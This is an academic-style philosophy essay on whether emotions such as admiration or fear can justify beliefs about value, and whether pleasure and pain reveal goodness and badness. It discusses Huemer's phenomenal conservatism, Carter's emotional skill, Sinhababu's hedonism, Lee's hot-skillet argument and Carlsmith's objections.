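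In a passage that Carter quotes, Christine Tappolet argues that just as someone who sees a poppy as blue has some justification for believing that it is blue, someone who feels afraid of a thing has some justification for believing that it is fearsome. Döring, in *Seeing What to Do*, treats emotions as affective perceptions and argues that we need them to explain how reasons can move people to act, a recurring problem since Hume.

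Graham Oddie made a similar proposal about desires in 2005, arguing that they support judgments about goodness in the way emotions are supposed to support judgments about danger or admirability. If he is right, the woman's desire for the music to continue is itself a way in which its continuing seems good to her. The man's desire to turn doorknobs is a difficulty for this proposal, since nothing about turning them seems good to him. Oddie would probably have to say that a bare urge is not a desire in the relevant sense.

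The claim is attractive partly because it might end a regress. The woman might support her belief that the performance was good with the belief that restraint is a merit in this piece. But that is also a belief about value, and someone can ask what supports it. If every such belief needs another to support it, her justification goes on for ever or round in a circle. Her admiration is not a belief, so it might support a belief about value without needing another belief to support it. Cowan, in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, adds that we could then experience value without a special faculty of rational intuition. The claim therefore offers one possible reply to Mackie's complaint about how anyone could detect values.

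Carter uses an example to argue that beliefs about value can't be justified by other beliefs alone. You hear soft noises in your dresser drawer, open it, and find a hissing cobra. You are now justified in believing that what is in the drawer is fearsome. You weren't before you opened it, although Carter thinks the belief fit equally well with your other beliefs then. Carter concludes that experience must make the difference. That seems right, but the experience need not be fear. A snake handler who stayed perfectly calm would also be justified in thinking the cobra dangerous as soon as he saw it.

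### Huemer's principle

The most general argument that emotions can justify beliefs relies on Michael Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism, which holds that if something seems true to you, you thereby have at least some justification for believing it. Huemer intended the principle to cover how things seem in perception, in memory and to the intellect. Pryor's dogmatism restricts it to perception. If we extend Huemer's principle to emotions, then the woman had some justification for her belief as soon as the performance seemed admirable to her.

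Peter Markie raised a well-known problem for the principle. Two people panning for gold look at the same gold nugget. One has learned to recognise gold by sight. The other has not, but he wants gold so badly that the nugget looks like gold to him. On Huemer's principle, both have some justification for believing that it is gold, but most people would say that only the expert does.

In *The prospects of emotional dogmatism*, Harrison (2020) applies the problem to emotions with an example from Michael Brady. A member of a hiring committee has a bad feeling about a candidate, who seems duplicitous to him. It is implausible that this feeling alone justifies him in believing that she is duplicitous, especially if it comes from a bias against women that he hasn't noticed. Defenders of the principle can reply that his justification is slight and easily defeated, and that we mistake slight justification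 for none.

Harrison answers this reply with a case about forgetting. A woman badly wants everyone to like her, and so comes to believe that anyone who remembers her name is fond of her. Whenever someone uses her name, she feels joy, and it seems to her that something very good has happened. As long as she knows that wishful thinking causes the joy, it doesn't justify her in believing this. Years later she has forgotten the cause, and the principle implies that her joy now does justify her. It would be strange if she could become a better judge simply by forgetting something. Huemer has said that a belief kept in memory is justified only if the person was justified in adopting it, but Harrison points out that this doesn't help here, because each new feeling of joy produces a new belief.

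The principle might work better with a further condition. Elijah Chudnoff holds that an experience justifies a belief only if it also seems to make the person aware of a truthmaker for the belief, meaning something that makes it true. Harrison argues that for emotions this condition is either too weak or too strong. If the truthmaker is the candidate's duplicity, the biased interviewer meets the condition, since he already seems to be aware of her duplicity. If the truthmaker consists of ordinary features that would make her duplicitous, his experience doesn't justify his belief, but the condition also excludes much innocent awe and amusement, because people often find a joke funny without being aware of everything that makes it funny.

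Carter reaches a similar conclusion. If the principle is loose enough to include emotions, it will have trouble excluding the wishful prospector, and tightening it to exclude him may well exclude emotions too. The pebble looks the same to both prospectors, so they probably differ in how it came to look that way.

### "Why do you feel that?"

Brady has argued that emotions differ from perceptions in a way that no version of Huemer's principle could get around. If someone asks why you see a tree in the park as a tree, the question makes little sense unless she wants to know about your eyes and brain. But she can always ask why you are afraid of a dog or in awe of a painting, and she will expect you to give a reason. If an emotion needs reasons of its own, it seems unsuited to ending a chain of justification.

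Mitchell (2017), in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, denies that it always makes sense to ask what justifies an emotion. Suppose a man crying after a funeral tells an acquaintance that he is sad because someone close to him has died. If she then asked why he was sad about *that*, he could do little but repeat himself. Mitchell concludes that some emotions present themselves as already sufficiently justified. This is not entirely convincing, because a question can be pointless when its answer is obvious. The man is sad because he loved the person who died, and that is a reason.

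Mitchell's explanation of why the question *usually* makes sense is more helpful. Someone who fears a house spider experiences it as dangerous to her. She can be wrong about the spider or about its relation to her, since house spiders are dangerous to flies but not usually to people. Emotions also involve a feeling for or against their object, which seeing a red table does not. Because emotions can go wrong in more ways, we have reason to question them more often, but they may still justify a belief when nothing has gone wrong.

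Cowan instead grants that emotions can be based on good or bad reasons. At a work Christmas party, James tells his colleagues intimate details about his partner, and is later overcome with guilt. His guilt is based on his belief about what he said, and if that belief were unjustified, the guilt would justify nothing. But Cowan argues that the guilt adds to the belief, which is only about what James told his colleagues. The guilt can support the conclusion that telling them was *wrong*, even if James hasn't first justified a moral principle that implies it. Cowan compares this to the view that mental states depend on the brain but are something over and above it.

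This reply gives up part of the original claim, since Cowan admits that on his proposal emotions do not provide immediate justification and do not stop the regress altogether. They only provide a starting point for beliefs about value. For the concert-goer that would be enough, as long as she had heard the phrasing correctly. But James also has background commitments, such as that his partner matters to him and that trust is important in a relationship. Cowan says none of these directly supports the conclusion that James acted wrongly. A critic could fairly suspect that they provide most of the justification, since "trust is important, and I have just broken it" is already close to an argument for that conclusion.

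Other perceptualists try to show that emotions can be perceptions and still answer to reasons. Milona, in *What Perceptualists Can Say About Reasons for Emotion*, distinguishes fundamental from non-fundamental assessment in terms of reasons, and argues that emotions, like sensory experiences, are open only to the non-fundamental kind. Yip (2025), in *Honing the Haptics of the Heart*, argues that adult emotions become answerable to reasons because children learn, as they grow up, to construe the world in certain ways and to regulate their emotions together with the people around them. On his account, a woman's upbringing among people who love the cello could help make it reasonable to ask her why she admires a cellist.

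Brady has also argued that emotions would have to justify themselves. On a fitting-attitude view, to judge that a dog is dangerous is partly to judge that fear of it is fitting. So if your fear is a reason to judge that the dog is dangerous, it is also a reason to think that your fear is fitting, which looks circular. Mitchell replies that the bare fact that you are afraid does not justify your judgment. In fear, the dog appears dangerous independently of your fear, and you experience your aversion as suited to the danger. But an arachnophobe may experience her revulsion as a mere habit that the spider sets off, and Mitchell thinks that such a fear is not intelligible to her in the same way.

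Cowan replies that something can confer a status on other things without being able to confer it on itself. For example, a Catholic priest can hear other people's confessions but not his own. Cowan admits that the analogy is loose, but he mentions that a related worry arises for every theory on which experiences justify beliefs. If the fact that a wall looks red is a reason to believe that it is red, it also seems to be a reason to believe that the look is accurate. Few people conclude from this that the way things look is never evidence of how they are.

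### Standing in for the facts

Suppose a walker is frightened when she sees a bull lower its head and paw the ground. If someone asks why she thinks the bull is dangerous, she will mention the pawing. "Because I'm afraid of it" would be a poor answer. On this objection, her fear is only a proxy for the facts that prompted it, like a colleague's summary of a report, which you no longer need once you have read the report.

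Vahid (2025), in *The perceptual model*, replies that the objection overlooks the difference between the reasons there are and the reasons a person possesses. The pawing is a reason to think the bull dangerous even if the walker is looking the other way, but she doesn't possess that reason until she is suitably related to it. Vahid thinks that a single event can be described more thinly, as an emotional response, or more thickly, as possessing a reason to believe something. If so, the walker's fear is how she comes to possess the reason the pawing provides, rather than a second reason competing with it.

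This would explain why "because I'm afraid" sounds wrong as an answer, since it mentions possessing the reason but not the reason itself. But a farmer who has kept bulls all his life sees the pawing and knows what it means without feeling anything, so people can evidently possess reasons to believe in danger without fear. Vahid's reply is more plausible for the concert hall. The bored neighbour heard the cellist hold back before the climax as clearly as the woman did, but it didn't strike him as a merit of the performance. Perhaps he would have to admire the restraint to have it as a reason.

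A person can also have a feeling before noticing the facts that it supposedly stands in for. Mitchell observes that people often see that a painting is beautiful without being distinctly aware of the brushwork and colours that make it so, and that critics spend much of their time pointing out such features to people who have already seen the beauty. A defender of the objection can say that these viewers had registered the brushwork without noticing it. Even so, their feeling would be their only sign that there was something worth looking for.

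### A sense with no organ

We see with our eyes and hear with our ears, but it isn't obvious what we could perceive value with. Whiting (2012), in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, argues that we have nothing to perceive it with. The five senses are poor candidates. Sights and sounds normally come directly from the things we see and hear, whereas an emotion usually comes from another mental state, such as a thought or the sight of a snake. Being angry is also nothing like seeing something. And people who are blind and deaf can feel fear, just as people with no sense of smell or taste can feel disgust.

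Perceptualists usually say that we perceive value through feeling itself. Whiting, however, argues from introspection that feelings do not present anything. When he is frightened, he finds an unpleasant, edgy sensation in his guts and limbs, but nothing in it presents a dangerous object, whereas a visual experience of an apple plainly presents an apple. Someone might object that a man's smugness on realising that he built a fine house is clearly about the house. Whiting replies that the smugness consists of a realisation, which is about the house, and a pleasant feeling that is not about anything. He also denies that the feeling could represent something without seeming to, because he thinks a conscious feeling simply is the way it feels.

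Yip's attractive reply is that emotion resembles touch more than sight. We learn about some properties of things by feeling how they affect us. When someone leans on a table, for instance, she feels pressure in her palm and thereby feels that the table is hard. An edgy sensation might reveal danger in a similar way, without containing anything like a picture of it. Tappolet prefers a liberal account of perception, on which the differences between emotions and sensory experiences matter less. Johnston doesn't need an extra sense organ, because he thinks affect refines the senses we already have. On his view, the woman heard the merit of the phrasing with her ears, and admiration helped her hear it. Wedgwood suggests that affect may disclose values even if it isn't literally a way of sensing them.

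Some perceptualists now compare emotions with experiences that combine several senses, such as watching and hearing someone speak. Thomson (2025), in *Emotions are Not Multi-Modal Perceptions*, argues that this analogy also fails, and that emotions are modes of processing and do not represent anything. If that is right, the woman's delight did not present the performance as good, though it may have changed how she processed what she heard.

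A feeling could be evidence of value without being a perception of it, as a rash can be evidence of an allergy. So the lack of a sense organ for value doesn't settle whether the woman's delight supports her belief. But it does leave us without an account of how the goodness of a performance could affect a listener's feelings, and calling those feelings perceptions doesn't provide one. With sight, we know roughly how light from a red wall reaches the eye, and therefore what would make a wall look red when it isn't.

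### Emotional skill

Carter thinks that emotions can justify beliefs about value, but only when they come from skill. He reaches this view by rejecting two simpler ones. The first, Huemer's principle, has a problem with the case of the wishful prospector. The second is that emotions justify beliefs because they are reliable, but it is far from clear that they are. Adam Pelser has argued that virtuous people have reliable emotions, since part of being virtuous is feeling the right things towards the right objects. Carter answers that virtuous people are a minority, whereas nearly everyone has reliable eyesight.

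Carter thinks that even perfectly reliable emotions would not be enough to justify beliefs about value. Carter imagines a kindly demon who controls Tim's emotions, making him afraid whenever something fearsome is nearby and making him admire people whenever they are admirable. Tim always trusts his emotions, so his beliefs about value are true. Without the demon, his emotions and beliefs would be unreliable. In Carter's view, Tim is not justified because he deserves no credit for getting things right.

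In a companion case, a man's emotions respond to the right things without any help, but he can't interpret them. Left to himself, he would feel fear at something fearsome and conclude that it was funny. The demon corrects his interpretation each time. His beliefs are also true, but Carter thinks he isn't justified either.

Carter infers that an emotion justifies a belief about value only when the person uses two skills. Generative emotional skill is the ability to feel the appropriate emotion when the relevant value is present. Doxastic emotional skill is the ability to move from that emotion to the right belief. The person must also be in a fit state and a suitable situation to use these skills. A woman in severe pain may feel no admiration for someone admirable, though she still has the ability to admire. Skills can occasionally fail, so a justified belief may still be false.

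Someone with excellent generative skill would seem to need hardly any doxastic skill, since she could believe whatever her emotions suggested. Carter accepts this and borrows a comparison from John Greco. A footballer who taps in an easy goal after a brilliant pass has used a modest ability, unlike a player who isn't paying attention when the ball bounces off his head into the net.

This account explains the difference between the two prospectors, and it also applies to the concert. Growing up among cellists might have given the woman generative skill, which must include not being delighted when the playing is bad, or it might have left her with a delight that any cello sets off. Checking whether her delight usually leads her to true beliefs isn't enough to tell which. Suppose she goes to a hundred recitals, ninety of them good, and is delighted by all hundred. Ninety per cent of her beliefs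 will be true, but only because she goes to good recitals. Since she is just as likely to be delighted by a bad performance as by a good one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her delight is no evidence that a performance is good.

If she does have the skill, Carter thinks she is justified whether or not she knows she has it. So he would say she needn't establish that her delight is reliable before relying on it. That won't help her much after her brother's story, when she wants to know whether she is skilled or merely conditioned. We could test a wine taster's palate by looking for a key in the barrel, but to test her skill at detecting merit, we would need another way to tell which performances were good, and it would probably involve someone's feelings.

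### If feelings only direct attention

Even if all the perceptualists are wrong and an emotion never justifies a belief about value, emotions could still help people find what does. Johnston quotes Michael Stocker's observation that at a party a hungry guest will notice the food and a collector will notice the antiques. Similarly, the woman's delight may make her listen more closely and so notice how the cellist delays the climax.

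Brady develops this idea in *Emotional Insight* (2013). He thinks that emotions keep our attention on their objects and move us to look for reasons that bear on whether the emotion is accurate. He also thinks that when we consider value, we chiefly want to understand why something is good, not merely to know that it is. Cowan rejects much of Brady's case against emotional justification, but he uses the point about understanding to explain why "I feel guilty" is a weak answer when someone asks what was wrong with a lie. The answer may be good evidence that the lie was wrong, but it does not show that the speaker understands why.

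If feelings only direct attention, the woman need not worry much about her childhood. Praise may be why she listens to cellists so closely, but other people can check anything she notices against the recording. She may still have missed something. A driver in a hurry notices every slow car and few of the fast ones, and a delighted listener may likewise notice mostly merits, while a bored one notices mostly faults. So the woman should listen again for faults in the cellist's playing, and her neighbour should listen for merits.

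Suppose that a month later she remembers being overwhelmed but can't recall any details of the playing. On this view her delight was never evidence, so she now has no reason to think that the performance was good. Most of us would think she has some reason, particularly if the performances that delighted her in the past have generally seemed good when she heard them again and the ones that didn't move her have not. But she would then be inferring from her delight's good record, which is an ordinary inductive argument and not immediate justification.

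Attention also doesn't explain how she recognises a merit once she has found one. Her neighbour can listen again, notice the delayed climax, and think it only made the piece longer. They agree about what the cellist did but not about whether it was good. If she has only her admiration to go on, she is using it as evidence after all. If she has something else, such as a judgment that the delay suits the rest of the piece, she still has to explain how she came to know that without ever relying on how the music made her feel.

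## Pleasure and pain as instances of good and bad

The woman seems to know already that she had a good evening, whatever she can find out about the cellist, because she enjoyed herself and enjoyment is good. Some philosophers think no knowledge of value is more secure than this. On their view, her pleasure is itself good, just as the pain of a burn is itself bad, so it need not be a sign that something else is good. This avoids the perceptualists' difficulty of explaining how the merit of a cellist's phrasing could affect a listener's feelings. Her pleasure is already one of her feelings, so she needs no extra sense to detect it.

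Philosophers have defended different versions of this idea that are easy to confuse. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, argues that all we can know about morality is that pleasure is good and whatever follows from that. Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, thinks that "good" in its most basic sense refers to the way pleasure feels. Lee, in *Metaethical Experientialism*, claims only that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like can know that it is bad. He leaves open what else is good or bad.

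### Sinhababu's argument from disagreement

Sinhababu begins by attacking almost everything that people believe about morality. In any moral disagreement, he says, at least one side is wrong. People disagree widely about morality, so a great many moral beliefs are false. When error about a subject is that common, we should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable process. But with so much error, there seems to be no reliable process for forming moral beliefs, so we should give them all up.

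Sinhababu's most vivid example comes from the *Odyssey*. After Odysseus has killed his wife's suitors, his son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with the suitors. The killings are a minor event in a happy ending, and nobody in the poem thinks of avenging them. Sinhababu concludes that the ancient Greeks disagreed deeply with us about murder. He sets aside disagreements that come only from different factual beliefs, as when two doctors both want to heal a patient but disagree about whether a medicine works. He thinks such cases are rarer than they seem, because people often adopt factual beliefs to suit their moral ones. People who feel entitled to eat meat, for instance, find it easy to believe that animals don't suffer much.

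Whether common errors among our moral beliefs show that a process is unreliable depends on how many of those beliefs it produced. Suppose that fifty out of a hundred moral beliefs are false and that moral intuition produced ninety of the hundred. Even if the other ten are all false, intuition produced at least forty of the errors, so at most fifty of its ninety beliefs, or about 56%, are true. The same reasoning limits the reliability of any process that produces most of our moral beliefs, but a process that produced only one or two of the hundred could still be perfectly reliable.

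Sinhababu agrees with perceptualists that admiration, guilt and similar feelings cause moral beliefs in the way that experiences of colour cause beliefs about colour. But since these feelings produce most of our moral beliefs, he blames them for most of our moral errors. People disagree about music at least as much as they do about morality, so the same reasoning seems to count against the woman's belief about the cellist.

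He also doesn't think that we can escape by making our moral beliefs coherent, because coherence with untrustworthy beliefs is worth nothing. Analysing moral concepts is reliable but shows us little. It may show that an action is better in one respect if it produces more good, but not that anything is good.

Many people will reject the argument at its first step. If expressivists are right, or if Street is right that each person's own attitudes set the standard for her, then two people can disagree about morality without either being mistaken. Sinhababu says he assumes these views are false, so his argument is a problem mainly for realists.

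Sinhababu also treats agreement and disagreement differently. Perhaps every culture thinks that people should provide for their elderly parents. He suggests that parents have taught their children this because it suits parents, and that we should prefer such explanations once we know moral error is common. That is reasonable if error is common across all of morality, but he admits that he cannot measure how much disagreement there is or say exactly how much his argument needs. Someone might think that people are unreliable about sex and war but fairly reliable about whether to feed a hungry child.

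### The brightness of yellow

Sinhababu himself rejects the sceptical conclusion, because he thinks one reliable process, phenomenal introspection, produces a small number of moral beliefs. Phenomenal introspection means attending to one's own experience to find out what it is like. Someone who looks at a lemon and attends to her experience of yellow can notice that it is bright. Sinhababu thinks someone who attends to her pleasure can likewise notice that it is good. He reports that when he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something pleasant and is convinced again.

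Sinhababu's later essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, adds a comparison with Galileo. Galileo's telescope had proved reliable about distant things on earth, which gave him a reason to trust it about the moons of Jupiter. Introspection is reliable about whether a sound seems loud, so Sinhababu thinks we have reason to trust it about whether pleasure is good. The same reasoning covers other people's pleasure, because if another person had exactly the woman's experience, it would have the same brightness, loudness and goodness as hers.

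Some people believe that certain pleasures are bad. A man brought up to be ashamed of sex, for example, may believe this about sexual pleasure. Sinhababu says that the man's shame or disgust produces this belief, and that introspection alone would lead him to conclude that the pleasure was good.

But Sinhababu rejects this kind of argument when his opponents use it. Some philosophers think that we know moral truths by a rational intuition that has already proved reliable in mathematics. He answers that a process can be reliable in general but useless on one topic, as a compulsive gambler may be a good witness about most things but not about the next spin of the roulette wheel. Introspection could likewise be reliable in general but not about goodness. Sinhababu would say that disagreement has shown intuition, but not introspection, to be unreliable. Yet he can say this only because he attributes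 every unfavourable judgment of pleasure to some other process, and a defender of intuition could similarly attribute bad moral judgments to prejudice or self-interest. Astronomers could also check Galileo's observations with better telescopes, but it is hard to think of a comparable check on whether introspection has detected goodness or only pleasantness.

An argument in the later essay might close this gap. Sinhababu defines a good thing as one that should please every possible being with moral feelings. He explains "should" as accuracy, so something should please you if your pleasure would represent it accurately. Some representations are accurate because they resemble their objects. If you feel sad with a friend who is sad, your empathy is accurate, but if she is secretly happy, it isn't. Pleasure resembles only other pleasure, so pleasure is what should please everyone and is therefore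 goodness.

This depends heavily on the idea that a feeling is accurate when it resembles what it is about. But a walker's fear of a bull seems accurate if the bull is dangerous, even if the bull isn't afraid of anything. Sinhababu prefers resemblance because it makes pleasure accurate about the same thing for every possible being, while other theories let this vary between beings. That is a reason to accept resemblance only if one already thinks that morality must be the same for all beings. Resemblance also has the odd implication that if the concert-goer's delight is accurate about anything, it is accurate about the pleasure that she and other listeners got from the music, not about the phrasing.

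### "Good" as the name of a feeling

Hewitt, who now writes as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, thinks that all pleasant experiences share a felt quality and that this quality is intrinsic goodness. Unpleasant experiences share an opposite quality, which is badness. She calls these qualities normative qualia ("qualia" is the philosophical term for the felt qualities of experience). She thinks we get our idea of goodness from feeling pleasure, much as we get our idea of how red looks from seeing red things, so a person who had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would lack the idea.

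Hewitt imagines a scientist listing everything that people experience. After describing the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities, which she finds she can describe only as "good" and "bad". Hewitt takes this to refute the common view that a description of how things are never includes a judgment of value, since a complete description of human experience would have to include one.

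Sinhababu thinks we find out by investigation that goodness is pleasure, as chemists found out that water is H2O. Hewitt instead thinks pleasure is intrinsically good by definition, which exposes her to an argument G. E. Moore published in 1903. Moore said that if "good" just meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be like asking whether pleasure is pleasant. But people can seriously wonder whether pleasure is good. Allan Gibbard similarly tests definitions by asking whether their denials make sense. "Not everything pleasant is good" seems to make sense, so "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing.

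Hewitt accepts the test but thinks this sentence is a poor one to try it on, because "good" has several uses. A child who likes the taste of cough medicine may drink the whole bottle, so a pleasant taste can have bad consequences. An ascetic who says that pleasure is always bad may mean that something more important always outweighs it. People also confuse the feeling of pleasure with their attitude toward it. A woman whose pastor taught her that pleasure was sinful may feel uneasy whenever she thinks of it, and may take that unease as evidence about pleasure itself.

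To avoid these confusions, Hewitt asks the reader to consider the claim that all pleasant experiences are intrinsically and unqualifiedly bad. She expects most people to find it hard to understand. Gibbard might answer that the claim is crazy but not incoherent, like the claim that it is good to clasp one's hands for no further reason. Hewitt thinks we would not even know what such a speaker meant by "good".

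She may be right about that speaker, but a critic doesn't have to say anything so extreme. Nihilists hold that nothing is good or bad, so they think that pleasure is neither. Most people would understand a nihilist who said "Pleasure feels wonderful, but nothing is really good, and that includes pleasure", even though the claim is probably false. Lee makes a similar point about pain. If "pain is bad" were true by definition, nihilists would have to deny that anyone is ever in pain, and they plainly don't have to. Lee thinks that people who deny that pain is bad are mistaken, but that they are not talking nonsense.

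### The hot skillet

Lee wants to keep the close connection between how pain feels and its badness without turning it into a definition. He argues against a principle he calls the epistemic gap, that no ethical conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. He accepts that the principle may hold for most of ethics, including claims about obligation, but he thinks it fails for the value of experiences. On his view, what an experience is like makes it good or bad, and knowing what it is like puts you in a position to know which.

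Lee asks the reader to heat a skillet for three minutes over a medium flame, press a hand against it for several seconds, and consider what that is like. The reader then asks whether anyone who had exactly that experience would be having a bad one. A vivid memory of a burn would presumably serve as well as a new one. Lee takes the badness of the burn as a starting point and asks whether any argument forces us to abandon it. He doesn't claim that the exercise would convince a determined sceptic.

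Lee uses "bad" to mean bad in itself and to some extent, so the pain of a dentist's drill can be bad even if the treatment is worth it. He compares his view to the common one that facts about microscopic particles settle the facts about tables and chairs, although nobody can define "table" in terms of particles. Likewise, he doesn't say that "bad" means "painful". He also doesn't say that only experiences matter, so someone who thinks that friendship and knowledge are good in themselves can accept everything he says about the skillet.

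Some pains seem good, such as the burn of a chilli or the ache of a deep massage. Lee replies that these are good because of how the whole experience feels. If so, we may not be able to conclude that an experience is bad just from knowing that it hurts, and may also need to know how the rest of it feels.

Lee's most original argument concerns a person he calls a hedonic invert. When the invert burns his hand, it hurts as much as it would hurt you, but he concludes from how it feels that the experience is good. Some philosophers think that a perfectly rational person could believe that killing people for fun is permissible. Lee knows of nobody who has said that a perfectly rational person could believe that pain is good and pleasure bad, and his theory would explain why. On that theory, the invert has evidence that pain is bad, but he treats it as evidence that pain is good. The person who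 approves of killing makes a terrible mistake, but he need not have misused his evidence in this way.

The invert does seem more confused than other people with strange values, but another reason for this may be that he is hard to imagine clearly. If he snatches his hand off the skillet, we doubt that he really thinks the pain is good, and if he leaves it there and smiles, we doubt that it hurts him as it would hurt us. A subjectivist could add that the invert's belief conflicts with his own attitude, because he wholeheartedly wants the pain to stop. The case fits Lee's theory well but gives little reason to prefer it to subjectivism.

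### "Feels good" and "is good"

*Against meta-ethical hedonism*, by Carlsmith, gives the best-developed objection to views of this kind. It argues against the claim that we have special access to the value of pleasure and pain, and to no other values. Carlsmith grants that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that people know this feel with unusual directness, which philosophers call direct acquaintance. He also says he has very strong convictions about the value of pleasure. But he asks how anyone could learn from acquaintance with a feeling that the feeling is good.

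Carlsmith argues that the feeling that something is good can't be evidence that it is good, whether or not value is part of the natural world. By "natural" he means anything that belongs to a description of how things are, as opposed to how they ought to be. Feelings count as natural in this sense, even if physics can't explain them.

Suppose goodness is a non-natural property that pleasure has in addition to its natural ones. If eating bricks had this property instead, or if the property didn't exist, pleasure would feel just as it does now, and people would still believe it was good. Being acquainted with the feeling therefore wouldn't help anyone find out which things are good.

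Carlsmith imagines a hedonist arguing with a nihilist. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good, and that he couldn't be wrong about how it feels. The hedonist concludes that pleasure *is* good. The nihilist objects that by "feels good" he meant only to describe what pleasure is like, and that he never agreed anyone has a reason to promote it. According to Carlsmith, the hedonist has equivocated, using "good" first for a feeling and then for a value.

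The comparison with yellow has the same weakness. Brightness is part of what an experience of yellow is like, so anyone acquainted with the experience is acquainted with its brightness. If goodness is a further property, it is not part of what pleasure is like, so someone could introspect on pleasure without detecting its goodness. A hedonist could claim that introspection also reveals this further property, but that is a much bolder claim, and people with other values can make equally bold claims about rational intuition.

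Carlsmith gives an example of such a value. Phoebe, a physicist, has made it as clear as she can that she never wants to live in an experience machine, which would give her a more pleasant life that wasn't real. Her neighbour Allan, who is convinced that only pleasure and pain matter, drugs her and puts her in one anyway. Another neighbour, Wendell, judges that Allan has wronged her, however much pleasure she now feels. Wendell also judges that the pleasure of his hot bath is good. If he can't detect that goodness by introspection alone, it is unclear why he should keep one judgment and reject the other.

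Now suppose instead that goodness is a natural property. Then it is no mystery how we could detect it, but we need to know which natural property it is. It might be pleasantness, or whatever property regulates our use of the word "good", or whatever certain people would approve of under certain conditions. To choose between these, we need a theory of how the word gets its meaning. Wendell could not find out which theory is right by attending closely to how pleasant his bath is.

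Carlsmith thinks Hewitt equivocates in this way in the book she later published under the name Rawlette. If "good" means the way that pleasure feels, then Wendell is acquainted with the goodness of his bath. But that only means he is acquainted with its pleasantness. Any further conclusion depends on the definition, and he isn't acquainted with the definition's truth. Hewitt anticipated this charge. She says that she identifies felt goodness with moral goodness deliberately, and thinks it is no accident that we use one word for both. The shared word is weak evidence, however, since we also use "sharp" for both knives and pains. Her case has to rest on her answer to Moore, which leaves nihilism looking coherent.

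The dilemma is less damaging to Lee. He takes facts about the value of experiences to be natural facts, distinguishes the two senses of "feels bad" himself, and still finds it plausible that an experience with that unpleasant feel makes things worse. He admits that he hasn't explained why the feel would make things worse, but says people can reasonably believe that facts about particles determine facts about tables without agreeing on why.

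The comparison with tables is not quite fair, because someone who knew where all the particles were could work out that they formed something flat and solid on four legs, and anyone who knows what tables are could conclude that it was a table. Nobody has a similar derivation for pain, only a very strong sense that its badness follows from how it feels. Lee thinks that this sense amounts to knowledge. Carlsmith hasn't shown that it doesn't, but he has shown that it isn't simply knowledge of what the pain is like, which the nihilist also has. Someone who relies on this sense can hardly object in principle when Wendell relies on an equally strong sense that Allan wronged Phoebe. This is a serious problem for Sinhababu, who needs our knowledge of pleasure's goodness to come from a more reliable source than Wendell's judgment, but it would not trouble Lee, who never said that only pleasure and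 pain matter.

### Mistakes about one's own experience

Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that people know their own experiences very well. Schwitzgebel (2008) denies this in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, arguing that we are "prone to gross error" about our current experience, even when we reflect on it carefully and at length. One of his examples is the question of whether all instances of joy share a distinctive feeling.

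Hewitt and Sinhababu both think all pleasures share a single felt quality, but this isn't obvious. Feldman, who takes pleasure to be an attitude, thinks pleasures have almost nothing in common in the way they feel, and the pleasure of a hot bath does seem very unlike the satisfaction of winning at chess. Sinhababu answers that looking at a lemon and looking at a sunny sky are also very different experiences, but both are bright. He adds that if pleasures turned out to feel good in several fundamentally different ways, there would be several kinds of goodness. This would save his claim that each pleasure is good, but might make it hard to say which of two pleasures was better.

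*Introspective Insecurity* maintains that Schwitzgebel's argument falls short of its aims, but suggests that some kinds of experience are harder to introspect than others. Severe pain is probably among the easiest. Sinhababu notes that even Schwitzgebel thinks people can reliably tell whether they are in serious pain. People can still make brief mistakes, though these don't persist when the pain is severe. In an example Carlsmith takes from David Chalmers, someone who expects a burn may at first mistake a cold touch for a hot one.

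Schwitzgebel concedes only that we can tell when we are in pain, not that we can tell that pain is bad. Lee mentions François Kammerer and Nicolas Delon, who argue that because introspection is fallible, we have reason to question whether pain is bad at all. Kammerer's argument appears in a paper about illusionism, the view that nothing is phenomenally conscious and that there is no such thing as what an experience is like. An illusionist can say that if introspection is wrong about whether pain has a felt quality, we should not trust it when it seems to show that the quality is bad.

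Lee regards illusionism as obviously false. He also points out that his theory is about what follows from the way pain feels, not about introspection, and that this could follow even if people were often wrong about how they felt. He is right, although anyone who wants to use the theory has to know what some experience is like. The doubts matter most for mild or mixed experiences. For example, the concert-goer might be unsure whether she was enjoying the slow movement or just relieved to be sitting down.

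A thought experiment from Lee makes complete scepticism about pain hard to accept. In it, you discover that a demon has caused all your experiences since birth. Your experiences of red tomatoes misled you, because there was never a tomato in front of you when you seemed to see one. But you would hardly conclude that nothing bad had happened whenever you were in agony. Lee infers that the badness belongs to the experience itself, so pain is more than a true or false representation that something bad is happening.

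### Is pain bad only because people dislike it?

A subjectivist can accept the verdict about the demon and explain it differently. She can say that the pains were bad because you hated them. Christine Korsgaard defends a view of this sort. She thinks that the painfulness of pain consists in our inclination to fight certain sensations. As evidence, she points out that lying down or taking a tranquilliser makes pain less horrible. Neither changes the sensations, but both make people less inclined to fight them.

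Hewitt replies that a pain normally consists of a sensation, which may be sharp or dull and seems to be somewhere in the body, and a feeling of badness. Patients on morphine often say that they still have the pain but no longer mind it, and she thinks the drug has removed the feeling of badness and left the sensation. Lying down might work in the same way. This answers Korsgaard's argument, because the sensation could stay the same while the whole experience felt less bad.

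The morphine case doesn't settle the matter, because a subjectivist can say that morphine removes an attitude and not a feeling. Austen Clark, for example, argues that the unpleasantness of pain is only a disposition to avoid it and has no feel of its own. Hewitt objects that Clark overlooks the possibility that aversion feels like something. It seems likely that it does, since few people would say that minding a toothache differs from not minding it only in what they are disposed to do.

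Lee has a more general reply, meant to work however hurting and dislike are related. The most natural view is that people dislike pain because it hurts. If so, and if their dislike explains why pain is bad, then its hurting also explains why it is bad, as Lee says it does. Alternatively, pain might hurt because people dislike it. Their dislike would then explain why pain feels the way it does, but the feeling could still explain why pain is bad, just as a fire can explain the smoke even if a match explains the fire.

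The remaining possibility is that hurting and being disliked are independent. Lee agrees that his theory would then be in trouble if pain were bad only because of the dislike. But he finds it incredible that someone could have an experience exactly like the worst pain you have ever had, except that he didn't dislike it, and that this wouldn't be bad for him. Lee doubts that anyone can really imagine such a case, but says that if we could, it would be very hard to believe that the experience wasn't bad for that person.

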